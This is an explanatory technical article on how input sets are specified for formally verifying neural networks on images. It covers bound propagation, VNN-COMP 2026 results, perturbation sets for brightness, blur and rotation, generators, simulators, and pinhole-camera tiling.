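# Specifying image inputs for the formal verification of neural networks

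## What a verifier needs to know about its inputs

Formal verification of a neural network means trying to prove mathematically that the network behaves correctly on every input in a stated set. That set is usually infinite, and testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. Researchers took the idea from software verification, and they want it most where a single wrong output can do serious harm, as in aircraft collision advisories or a car's vision system.

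Someone must specify the set of possible inputs before a verifier can check a network over it. A few inequalities are enough if the network reads a distance and two speeds, but nobody knows how to specify the set of real images that a camera could produce, so verifiers use a substitute for it.

### The verification query

A verification query has three parts: a trained network $f$, an input set $X$, and a condition $Q$ on the output. The question is whether

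$$\forall x \in X:\; Q(f(x)).$$

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) writes the specification as "for all $x$, $P(x)$ implies $Q(f(x))$", where $f$ is the network, $P$ picks out the members of the input set $X$, and $Q$ is the property the output must satisfy. An input in $X$ for which $Q(f(x))$ is false is a counterexample. The most common query is local robustness, where $X$ contains every image within some small distance of one photograph, and $Q$ requires the network to give all of them the same label as the photograph.

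In practice, the user gives the tool two files. One contains the network, and the other describes what a counterexample to the property would look like, usually in a language called VNN-LIB. The property is false if the tool finds an input that fits this description, and it holds if the tool shows that no such input exists. The tool may also run out of time and return no answer. The user supplies $X$, just as they supply the network, and the tool cannot check that it is the right set.

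### How verifiers answer it

A typical network alternates linear steps (weighted sums plus a constant) with a simple nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, $\max(0, z)$. A ReLU either outputs zero or passes its input through. Once one of these two cases is fixed for every ReLU, the whole network is a linear function and the query becomes easy, so exact methods search over the cases. Some use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. Others use mixed-integer programming, where a 0-or-1 variable records the case of each ReLU.

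Verification is difficult because a network with 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$ cases, about $10^{90}$. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced an SMT solver that handles the linear constraints at once and delays splitting a ReLU into its cases as long as it can, which made networks about ten times larger than before tractable. Still, *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) credits the same work with a proof that the problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every query.

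Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. Starting from limits on the inputs, it computes guaranteed limits on the values in the first layer, then the second, and so on to the output. The crudest version keeps one interval per value. A better one keeps linear bounds, expressions in the original inputs that lie below and above each value. If a ReLU's input $z$ can range from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, then

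$$a z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l} \qquad \text{for any } a \in [0,1],$$

and the tool is free to choose the slope $a$ that gives the tightest final bound. If the lower limit on the output already satisfies $Q$, the proof is finished.

Often the limits are too loose to show whether the property holds. The tool then uses branch and bound. It splits $X$ into smaller pieces, or fixes one ReLU as active or inactive, and bounds each subproblem separately, which gives tighter limits. The property holds if the tool proves it on every subproblem, and a counterexample in any subproblem refutes it.

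A verifier is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false on the stated set. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. Bound propagation without branching is sound but incomplete, because its bounds can be too loose to prove a true property. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes Reluplex as both sound and complete.

### What the tools can handle in 2026

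An annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs the leading tools on the same problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools and 3,373 queries in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. It answered 3,164 of the queries, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without branching, produced 544 proofs. Branching probably accounts for much of the gap, but not all of it, because SuperSimple ran on a machine with no graphics processor.

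The table gives the winner's results on five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Queries answered by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advisories) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | up to about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
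| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner had no trouble with the largest network in the table, but it failed on more than a third of the queries for the small transformers, which had two or three layers and an accuracy of around 60%, although each pixel could move by only one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. Difficulty also depends on the kind of nonlinearity and the size of the input set. Some of the VGGNet16 queries, for example, let only one pixel vary. The benchmarks' designers had also removed many easy cases (for the transformers and the CIFAR-100 networks, images that a basic bound method could already settle), so the last column isn't a success rate on ordinary problems.

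One tool, ACT, claimed all 200 transformer queries, while no other tool claimed more than 123. The benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which they found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose an unsound verifier. ACT's result needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it.

A verifier based on a sound algorithm can also give wrong results because of programming errors. Eight of the thirteen tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. For one of them, Agate, a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples produced hundreds of such failures. To catch such mistakes, the competition includes problems with known answers and problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Discrepancies caused by rounding are harder to eliminate. Many verification algorithms assume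 exact real arithmetic, while a deployed network computes with rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the boundary may therefore appear or vanish depending on the rounding.

### Aircraft sensors and cameras

The ACAS Xu networks have been the field's standard test case since Reluplex, largely because their inputs are easy to describe. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists its inputs: the distance $\rho$ to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles, the two aircraft's speeds $v_{\text{own}}$ and $v_{\text{int}}$, the time until vertical separation is lost, and the previous advisory. Engineers used 9 values for the time and 5 for the previous advisory, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations, so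 each takes the other five as inputs. A network scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

Every input is a physical quantity, and an engineer can say what range of it matters. In the list of properties that *SpecRepair* (2021) reproduces, the first has the input set

$$\rho \ge 55947.691, \quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 1145, \quad v_{\text{int}} \le 60,$$

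with both angles free, and requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay at or below 1500. In words: if the intruder is far away and much slower, that score stays under a fixed limit. There is hardly any room for dispute about which situations the proof covers. When researchers first ran these queries, some took days and some never finished; the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds each, and three tools answered all 186.

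Even here, proving that the network responds correctly in each of ten described situations doesn't prove that a flight will be safe. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed an early version in closed loop, meaning together with the motion of the aircraft, so that each advisory changes the next input, and found it unsafe. This gap comes from the choice of property, not from any doubt about what the inputs meant.

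There is no usable description of $X$ for camera images. The VGGNet16 network takes 150,528 numbers per image. With 256 brightness levels for each, the number of possible arrays has more than 362,000 digits, and nearly all of these arrays look like static. If a verifier took all of them as $X$, it would have to check properties such as "the network detects every pedestrian" on static, where they have no meaning. Restricting $X$ to sensible images requires a formula that defines a sensible image and locates the pedestrians in it. Girard-Satabin and colleagues point out that anyone with such a formula would already have solved the perception problem the network is meant to solve.

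Local robustness avoids this problem by considering only images close to an existing labelled photograph. A guarantee for a photograph of a street does not cover the same street an hour later in the rain.

### Putting a generator in front of the network

The common remedy is to describe images by how they arise. A generator $g$ is any function that turns a short list of parameters $s$ into an image. It may be a formula for brightness, a piece of rendering software, or a second neural network that has learned to produce pictures. The verifier then works on the composed function $f(g(s))$, and the query becomes

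$$\forall s \in S:\; Q\big(s,\, f(g(s))\big),$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed parameters. The stand-in for $X$ is now $g(S)$, everything the generator can produce from $S$.

$S$ can then be a plain box again, as with ACAS Xu, with limits on the angle and the distance. The property can also refer to what is in the picture, because $s$ records it. For example, it can require the estimated distance to be within a metre of the true distance, which is one of the parameters.

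If the generator is itself a neural network, $f(g(s))$ is a longer network with fewer inputs, and existing tools can analyse it. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) describes a line of work that replaces the camera with a learned generator and analyses the generator and controller as one low-dimensional network. VNN-COMP also has an image-generator benchmark, with five inputs per query. The drawback is that the tool must also propagate its bounds through the generator's layers. The first version of VNN-LIB could refer to only one network per query, so users had to combine the networks beforehand. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) allows several networks in one query.

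### An example with two pixels

Take a camera with two pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, pointed at a scene where one pixel darkens exactly as the other brightens. The generator is

$$g(s) = (s,\; 1-s), \qquad s \in [0,1].$$

Let the network be $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$ and let the property be $f(x) > 0$.

The property is false over the full square of pixel values. The output at $(0,0)$ is $-0.5$, so a verifier given the square as its input set will correctly return a counterexample. The property does hold on the generated images, because $f(g(s)) = s + (1-s) - 0.5 = 0.5$ for every $s$.

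Whether a tool can prove this depends on what information it keeps about the inputs. Interval propagation records that $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie in $[0,1]$, but not that both came from the same $s$. The two intervals describe the full square again, so the output bounds are $-0.5$ and $1.5$, and the proof fails even though the property holds.

Linear bounds keep $x_1 = s$ and $x_2 = 1-s$ as expressions in $s$. When the tool adds them, $s$ cancels and the lower limit is $0.5$, which proves the property. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) uses star sets, which work equally well. A star set consists of an anchor point plus multiples of some fixed directions, with linear constraints on the multiples. Here the anchor is $(0,1)$, the single direction is $(1,-1)$, and the multiple runs from 0 to 1, so the set is exactly the line segment of generated images.

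Branching can also make interval reasoning sufficient. It cuts the range of $s$ into $n$ equal pieces. On each piece, interval reasoning shows that the two pixels add up to at least $1 - 1/n$, so the output is at least $0.5 - 1/n$. Two pieces give a lower bound of exactly 0, which isn't enough, but three give $1/6$, which is. One parameter therefore needs only three boxes, but ten parameters, each cut in three, need 59,049, so it helps to keep the relations between pixels for as long as possible. A realistic generator contains ReLUs or smoother curves, so linear bounds lose some precision too, and the leading tools rely on both linear bounds and branching.

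### A sound proof and a true premise

Suppose, then, that a sound verifier has proved $f(g(s)) > 0$ for every $s$ in $[0,1]$. What follows about the camera? Nothing yet. The conclusion needs a further statement:

$$X_{\text{real}} \subseteq g(S),$$

where $X_{\text{real}}$ is the set of images the camera will deliver in use. This is the premise. If the property mentions $s$, the premise must also say that $s$ describes the scene correctly.

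Soundness concerns the verifier and the stated set, and others can check it by reading the algorithm or running the tool on problems with known answers. The premise that the stated set describes the real inputs is a claim about lenses, weather and roads. The verifier assumes this premise, and improving the verifier does not make it more likely to be true. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which places learned generators inside the property to be proved, describes the guarantee's dependence on the quality of the generator as an "obvious limitation".

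In the two-pixel case, suppose the camera delivers $(0.2, 0.2)$ at dusk. The output is $-0.1$ and the property fails. The proof is still correct, because $(0.2, 0.2)$ was outside the set of inputs it covered.

An approximate premise is sometimes enough. If every real image differs from some generated one by at most $\delta$ in each pixel, the output is at least $0.5 - 2\delta$, and the property holds if $\delta$ is below $0.25$. The dusk image is $0.3$ away from its nearest generated neighbour, which is too far for this guarantee to cover. The bound $\delta$ must also hold for every image the camera will ever take, which is again a claim about the world. Researchers can test it on real photographs but can't derive it from the network.

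The set can also include inputs that never occur. If the camera never delivers a completely black frame, the counterexample at $(0,0)$ is correct for the square but does not matter in practice. With a learned generator, a failed proof may mean that the network is faulty or that the generator produces nonsense for some parameters, and a person has to look at the image to find out which.

Containment also doesn't settle what a proof means to its user. An engineer who reads "intruder speed at most 60" knows when the guarantee applies. But the latent variables that a learned generator takes as input often don't correspond to anything people can name. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) observes that a guarantee over a range of such variables leaves open which conditions it covers. The range might include fog, for example, without the user being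 able to tell.

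## Noise and distortion written as formulas

The simplest input sets start from one labelled photograph $x$. A person writes a formula for the changes that shouldn't affect the network's answer, and every image the formula can produce belongs to the input set, called a perturbation set. The property to prove is local robustness. This approach doesn't require training a generator, and the parameters are usually quantities an engineer can interpret, such as an angle or an amount of brightness.

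### Norm balls

Most robustness proofs use the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$:

$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every pixel } i\}.$$

Each pixel may change by up to $\epsilon$ in either direction, independently of the others. The allowed images form a box with one interval per pixel, so bound propagation can start from it directly. This is a fair model of sensor noise that has a known limit and affects each pixel separately. It also covers attacks that change many pixels by amounts too small to see.

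An $\ell_\infty$ ball is a bad model of movement. If the black-white edge in a row of six pixels, $(0,0,0,1,1,1)$, moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes $(0,0,0,0,1,1)$ and the fourth pixel changes from 1 to 0. A ball around the original row therefore needs $\epsilon = 1$ to contain the shifted row. Since pixel values lie between 0 and 1, that ball contains every possible image, and verification would require proving that the network gives them all the same label.

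Changing the norm doesn't help much. The $\ell_2$ ball limits the square root of the summed squared changes. In a 32-by-32 greyscale image, moving a vertical black-white edge by one pixel changes 32 pixels by 1, so the two images are $\sqrt{32}$ apart. A ball of that radius also contains the images in which any other 32 pixels change by 1, which is enough to draw a small digit elsewhere in the picture.

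### Changes that fit exactly into a layer

Now suppose the only thing that changes is brightness: every pixel becomes $x_i + b$, with the same $b$ between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. The photograph is fixed, so $b$ is the only unknown. If the network's first layer computes $Wx + c$, then

$$W(x + b\mathbf{1}) + c = (W\mathbf{1})\,b + (Wx + c),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. The photograph has become part of the constants, and the result is a network with a single input. The verifier searches the interval $[-0.1, 0.1]$, and nobody has approximated anything.

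The $\ell_\infty$ ball with $\epsilon = 0.1$ contains all these images and many others. A verifier given the ball may return a counterexample that no uniform change in brightness could produce, as with the full square in the two-pixel camera example.

Real pixel values stop at 0 and 1, so a bright pixel can't get any brighter. Two ReLUs express this clipping exactly:

$$\min(\max(x_i + b, 0), 1) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i + b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i + b - 1).$$

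Contrast adds a second parameter, $(1+c)\,x_i + b$, and the expression is still linear because $x_i$ is a known number.

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, turned this trick into a general tool, Semantify-NN, which places layers that compute the distortion in front of any trained network and passes the longer network to an ordinary norm-ball verifier. They also wrote hue, saturation and lightness as ReLU layers. For comparison, they calculated how much each pixel's value could change and gave the verifier a box with a separate interval for each pixel.

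For one network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, the box method certified an average hue change of about 1.7 degrees on the colour wheel. The added layers raised this to 21 degrees, and splitting the hue range into parts raised it to 58. A grid search found failures at 87 degrees on average, so the average change the network can tolerate lies between 58 and 87 degrees. For lightness, the two figures were much closer. On a traffic-sign network, the certified change was 0.332 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the grid search found failures at 0.365. These averages come from 200 test images, each with a randomly chosen target label, so they are probably higher than they would be for a guarantee against every wrong label.

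Blur fits the same pattern. A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and the grid of weights is called the kernel. If the kernel moves from "leave the pixel alone" to "full blur" in proportion to a strength $z$ between 0 and 1, the image is

$$(1-z)\,x + z\,\mathrm{blur}(x),$$

which is linear in $z$. Brückner and Lomuscio (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, parameterised kernels for box blur, sharpening and camera shake linearly. With input splitting, Brückner and Lomuscio proved robustness on standard benchmarks where the baseline method could prove nothing, and they believe theirs is the first such method for camera shake. One should be careful about what $z$ means, though. In the formula above, half strength is a sharp picture mixed with a blurred one, which isn't the same as a shake half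 as long. The shorter shake needs its own kernel.

A bias field is a smooth change in intensity across the picture, such as one side being lit more strongly than the other. One way to write it is to multiply the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ by a polynomial:

$$x'_{ij} = x_{ij} \sum_{k=0}^{3}\sum_{l=0}^{3} c_{kl}\, i^k j^l.$$

The bias field formula has 16 coefficients and is linear in all of them. A benchmark in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) also has 16 parameters, compared with the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, and encodes the field in fully connected layers ahead of a network with eight convolutional layers. Having few inputs helps verification scale to larger networks. *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021) reports a tool that can analyse networks with up to 11 million parameters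 and 6.5 million ReLU nodes.

The tool still has to keep track of the fact that all the pixels depend on the same few coefficients. *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2023) trains networks to be easy to certify and finds that plain interval propagation often gives very loose bounds for bias fields. Keeping the bounds as expressions in the inputs raised certified robustness by up to 31% and also improved accuracy.

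A specification can also limit changes to the wave patterns that add up to an image, rather than changes to its pixels, as in *Robustness to Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Hanspal, De Palma and Lomuscio, 2025). Converting the wave patterns back to pixels is a linear step, so it too can be an exact layer.

### Rotation

Rotation has only one parameter, but it is much harder. To find the value of a pixel in the rotated image, the formula turns the pixel's position back by the angle $\theta$. The resulting point $(u, v)$ usually falls between four pixels of the original, so the formula takes an average that favours the nearest ones:

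$$p(\theta) = \sum_{k,l} x_{kl}\,\max(0, 1-|u-k|)\,\max(0, 1-|v-l|).$$

Since $u$ and $v$ contain sines and cosines of $\theta$, the pixel's value follows a curve with bends and corners. Bound propagation needs straight lines above and below this curve.

When a change comes in whole steps, a tool can run the network once for each possible value. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) counts the possible sizes of a blur kernel, which are whole numbers, so each can be checked this way. Mohapatra and colleagues did the same for shifts by whole pixels, in about a second per image or less. Angles are continuous, so a tool can't try them all, and even a million test angles between 0 and 90 degrees leave gaps where the network might fail.

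One could bound each operation in the formula separately, the cosine, then the products, then the sum, but the errors pile up. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced a tool called DeepG, which treats the whole calculation as one function of the angle and fits the lines to that. They work through one pixel of a handwritten digit, for angles $\phi$ between 0 and $\pi/4$ radians (45 degrees). DeepG samples five angles:

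| $\phi$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

A linear program then finds the closest line that stays at or below these points, here $1.07 - 0.90\phi$. The curve might still dip under this line between two samples. DeepG bounds how fast the gap between curve and line can change (a Lipschitz constant) and uses this bound to search for the largest dip. The search finds a dip of 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02. Lowering the line by both amounts gives $0.97 - 0.90\phi$, which is a sound lower bound at every angle in the range. DeepG finds the upper line the same way and repeats the procedure for every pixel.

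Even with perfect lines, a verifier couldn't handle a wide range of angles in one pass. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that when a verifier based on linear bounds certifies a set of images in one pass, it also certifies every weighted average of them. The average of a minus sign and the same sign turned by 90 degrees is a grey plus sign. If the network recognises this as a plus sign, the verifier can't certify the whole range in one pass, even if the network classifies every rotated minus sign correctly. The verifier has to split the range into pieces and prove each one separately.

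### How far the proofs reach

In its designers' experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, DeepG certified 87.8% of the correctly classified test images for every rotation up to 30 degrees either way, compared with 7.1% for interval bounds. For shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, DeepG certified 77.0% and interval bounds certified none.

Several small changes at once were harder to certify than one large one. DeepG certified only 34% of the digits when scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness all varied within narrow limits. Trying 100 random combinations per image found no failure on any digit, so it remains unknown whether the other two thirds are robust.

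Training affects certified rates as much as the verifier does. When Balunović and colleagues trained a digit-recognition network normally, they could certify 12% of images against two-pixel shifts. Training it on shifted images and adversarial noise raised this to 77%. The certified rates in this literature often come from networks trained for certification.

Researchers have since disagreed about how finely to split. In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) considered that splitting took too much computation, because each piece needs its own call to the verifier. They instead used tighter bounds, made of two line segments above the curve and two below. On a small convolutional network, with all rotations up to 10 degrees in a single piece, this raised the share of verified digits from 20% to 48%.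 Most of the advantage disappeared when they split the range. In a CIFAR-10 test that combined rotation and shearing, DeepG had certified 54.2% of images. Their stronger verifier certified 65.0% with plain linear bounds, and the extra segments added one percentage point.

Splitting takes little computation with Super-DeepG, the tool that Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) present in *Certified geometric robustness*. It keeps DeepG's lines but calculates them differently. They show that the best line always touches at least one sample, so the tool can use a closed formula to try a line through each sample, without a linear program. For the correction, it cuts the angle range into equal parts. In a part of width $w$, with Lipschitz constant $L$, the gap between curve and line can fall at most $Lw/2$ below its value at the midpoint. A graphics processor can do this for all pixels at once.

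They compared the methods on rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, for 98 correctly classified digits:

| Method | Size of each piece | Digits certified | Seconds per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | 6° | 86 | 48.4 |
| Piecewise linear bounds | 6° | 91 | 28.3 |
| Super-DeepG | 6° | 86 | 0.13 |
| DeepG | 1° | 98 | 210.7 |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 98 | 0.40 |

The result of 98 out of 98 comes from the finer pieces, since DeepG also reaches it given enough time. The time comparison somewhat favors the new tool, which ran on a graphics processor while DeepG ran on an older, ordinary processor. The row for piecewise linear bounds repeats published figures because Cohen and colleagues couldn't run that tool.

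Splitting doesn't make every kind of bound tight enough for certification. On a CIFAR-10 network with rotations up to 10 degrees, Super-DeepG certified 65 of 100 images (the network classified 74 correctly) in 1.9 seconds each. FGV, a fast tool that uses plain intervals, certified only 23, even with pieces of two millionths of a degree and more than seven minutes per image.

Larger images remain difficult to verify. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations up to 5 degrees, using a network not trained for the purpose. For full-size ImageNet classifiers, *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for the worst geometric transformation of each image. Among the 18 classifiers tested, those with more parameters tended to be more robust. The search takes a few seconds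 per image on a standard network, but finding the worst case "with high precision" is a weaker claim than a sound proof.

### When the formula fits the camera

All these proofs share the premise that the camera's next image will be an existing photograph altered by the formula. Because the formula describes its set of images exactly, it is easy to forget that the camera may produce an image outside that set.

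When a square picture rotates, its corners need values from outside the frame. The interpolation formula that Cohen and colleagues use fills them with zeros, which are black, while Mohapatra and colleagues extend the border pixels outwards. These formulas define different input sets, so a network could pass on one and fail on the other. Neither set contains the photograph a tilted camera would take, which would show more of the scene in the corners. Brightness formulas that subtract the same amount from every pixel have a similar problem, because dimming a lamp scales the light that reaches the camera.

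The person who writes the formula must also check that the original label is still correct after the transformation. A 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9, so a proof that the network still classifies it as a 6 would show that the network misclassifies the rotated image.

Many important changes have no formula of this kind. Rain alters reflections, contrast and visibility together, and its effects depend on what is in the scene. A new viewpoint reveals surfaces that the old photograph doesn't contain, so three-dimensional camera motion needs a model of the scene. For weather and lighting, some researchers learn the changes from pairs of images.

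Occlusion is a partial exception. A patch with a simple shape and a known range of positions is easy to write down, and *OccRob* (2023) describes an SMT-based method that is sound and complete for a fairly broad class of such patches. But *Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) gives the requirement that a network should recognise a bird even if something covers its beak. The beak is in a different place in every photograph, so a fixed set of pixels can't represent it. The paper uses a second network to find the beak, and the specification depends on that network being right.

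Even where the formula matches the real noise or distortion, the proofs for the 65 certified CIFAR-10 photographs apply only to those photographs. An operator could run the verifier on each new frame if a delay of seconds were acceptable. But new frames come without labels, so the verifier could show only that the network's answer stays the same under the changes the formula describes, not that the answer is correct.

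## Simulators and camera geometry inside the proof

A simulator removes the need for labelled photographs, because the parameters used to generate each image also specify what is in it. But the simulator then becomes part of the formula that the verifier must check.

### The simulator as part of the property

In CAMUS, Girard-Satabin and colleagues describe how to include a simulator in the proof. The simulator $g$ takes a configuration $s$, which lists everything needed to draw one scene (the road, the weather, the position of each pedestrian), and returns an image. The verifier must prove the property for every $s$ in the set of configurations $S$. For a realistic simulator, $s$ might contain thousands or millions of variables. Tools such as VerifAI also use simulators, but they sample scenes to look for failures and can't prove that there are none.

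CAMUS splits the network into a perception part $p$, which reads the image, and a reasoning part $r$, which decides what to do. The perception part should recover the configuration from the picture. Exact recovery is too much to ask, so the condition allows a tolerance:

$$\forall s \in S:\; \lVert s - p(g(s)) \rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

The user can drop parameters that don't matter, such as decorative details. A second proof then shows that $r$ obeys the traffic rules. For a country with different rules, the user has to redo only the proof about $r$, which has far fewer inputs than $p$.

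The two proofs can be combined only if $r$ tolerates the error in $p$. If $p$ locates pedestrians to within half a metre, $r$ must act safely even when a pedestrian is half a metre closer than reported. The tolerance also can't be arbitrarily small. Suppose a pedestrian is hidden behind a van, and two positions four metres apart give the same image. The output of $p$ is then at least two metres off for one of them. Girard-Satabin and colleagues note that, with a tolerance, the simulator needn't give a different image for every configuration, but the tolerance helps only if configurations with the same image are close together.

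Developers often train a single network to go from image to steering because this can work better than using two parts. Girard-Satabin and colleagues accept that using two parts may look like a step back, but they compare it to the coding rules for critical software, which ban some convenient constructs that make programs hard to check.

Their experiment is tiny. The simulator is only a Python script that draws one-pixel white obstacles on a black $N$-by-$N$ image. The bottom half of the image is a danger zone, and the network must output "change direction" if an obstacle appears there. The network has two hidden layers, the first with half as many neurons as the image has pixels and the second with a quarter as many. A tool called ONNX2SMT translates the trained network into SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. The researchers then add the limits on the pixel values and the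 property to be verified by hand.

In the 2019 preprint, Girard-Satabin and colleagues promised results for a later version. In their 2020 ECAI conference paper, they report that the solver z3 proved that the network never misses an obstacle. The proof took 0.04 seconds for 3-by-3 images, 30 seconds for 5-by-5 and 434 seconds for 7-by-7. A second solver, CVC4, reached the one-hour limit at 7-by-7, and two others proved nothing at any size. They report no proof that the network never raises a false alarm.

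It's unclear how many images the 7-by-7 proof covers. The paper reports 19,650 possible images, which is the number with at most three obstacles. A computer could run the network on all of those in moments, without any proof. But the only constraint the paper states on the solver's input is that each pixel is 0 or 1, which allows $2^{49}$ images, or about 560 trillion. If there was no further constraint, the proof is much stronger than one covering only 19,650 images. Either way, the formula contains a condition on the pixels instead of the drawing script, so the experiment doesn't show that a solver can reason through a simulator.

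Girard-Satabin and colleagues left that problem open. A solver would need a detailed enough description of the simulator to use its inner workings, so they suggest developing a special language for describing scenes and simulators. CEA List's *Trusted AI* (2020), a note from the institute where two of them worked, names a full-scale system as the next stage. Other researchers got further by choosing scenes simple enough to render with a few equations.

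### A runway edge seen through a pinhole

Most of these equations describe a pinhole camera, an idealised camera in which every ray of light passes through one point and there is no lens. A point $d$ metres ahead and $X$ metres to the side appears

$$u = \frac{F X}{d}$$

pixels from the centre of the image, where $F$ is the focal length measured in pixels. Take $F = 100$ and a runway 40 metres wide, seen from its centreline. At the near end, the right edge has $X = 20$, so $u = 2000/d$. If the distance can be anything from 250 to 500 metres, the edge lies between $u = 8$ and $u = 4$.

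To keep the picture to a single row, ignore the vertical direction and look only at the eight pixels to the right of the centre. The runway is white (1) and the grass is black (0). A pixel that contains the edge takes the fraction of its width that the runway fills, so pixel $k$, counting from 0, has the value

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u-k) - \mathrm{ReLU}(u-k-1).$$

| Distance (m) | $u$ | Pixels 0 to 7 |
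|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 400 | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 320 | 6.25 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.25, 0 |
| 250 | 8 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The images for all distances form a bent line in eight-dimensional space. The simplest set that contains this line is an interval image, which gives each pixel its own range. Here the first four pixels are always 1, and each of the other four can be anything from 0 to 1. The interval image also contains $(1,1,1,1,0,0,0,1)$, an image of a runway with a gap, which the camera can't produce at any distance.

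Cutting the range at 400, 333 and 286 metres removes the gap. Only one pixel changes within each piece, so the four interval images together contain exactly the true images. In a two-dimensional picture, many pixels change at once, so small pieces reduce the gap but don't remove it.

The other difficulty is the division by $d$. ReLU layers can't express the resulting curve exactly, so a tool that starts from the distance has to enclose it between lines. Over the full range, the curve lies below $12 - 0.016d$ and above $10.65 - 0.0142d$, which leaves the edge's position uncertain by up to 0.9 of a pixel. A tool that starts from $u$ avoids this problem because the formula for the pixels is already made of ReLUs.

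### Covering the camera's positions with tiles

In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, Yang and Rinard (2019) used interval images to check a network that estimates a camera's position on a road. Their specification consists of a state space, which contains every camera position of interest, and an observation process, which turns a position into an image. Because the position gives the right answer for each image, they could prove that the network is correct to within some error, not only that its answer is stable. They describe this as the first such proof for every input of interest.

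Their method, Tiler, divides the state space into small cells and treats each one separately. The cell gives the range $[l, u]$ of true values. Tiler computes an interval image that contains everything the camera can see from the cell, and a mixed-integer solver finds the range $[l', u']$ of the network's outputs on that interval image. The error is then at most

$$\max(u' - l,\; u - l').$$

For example, if the true offset lies between 3.0 and 3.1 and the network's output lies between 2.8 and 3.4, the error can't exceed 0.4. Even a perfect network gets an error bound as wide as the cell, so a tight bound requires small cells.

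To find the range of a pixel, Tiler follows a ray from the pixel through the focal point until it hits the road. As the camera moves within the cell, the ray sweeps over a patch of road, and the pixel's limits are the darkest and brightest values in that patch. Brightness on this road changes only from side to side, so Tiler only has to find the leftmost and rightmost points of the patch. The ray reaches each of these points when the camera is at a corner of the cell, or at a viewing angle where the ray runs straight across the road.

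In Yang and Rinard's experiment, the camera could shift up to 40 length units (roughly 2 metres) to either side and turn up to 60 degrees either way. The images had 32 by 32 pixels. They used 960,000 cells, each 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees, and solving took about 15 hours on 40 processors.

| | Proved error limit | Largest error found by sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Offset, whole state space | 12.66 units (63 cm) | 9.12 units (46 cm) |
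| Angle, whole state space | 7.13° | 4.08° |

The proved limits are fairly close to errors the network actually makes, so tighter bounding wouldn't lower them much. The large errors are also confined to a small part of the state space. For 99% of the state space, the proved limit on the offset error is 2.65 units, or about 13 centimetres.

Each added parameter multiplies the computation time. If the camera's height could also vary, in 100 steps, the same computation would take about two months. Larger cells don't necessarily reduce the time, because each problem becomes harder for the solver. In Yang and Rinard's tests, the total time rose again once cells were wider than 0.2.

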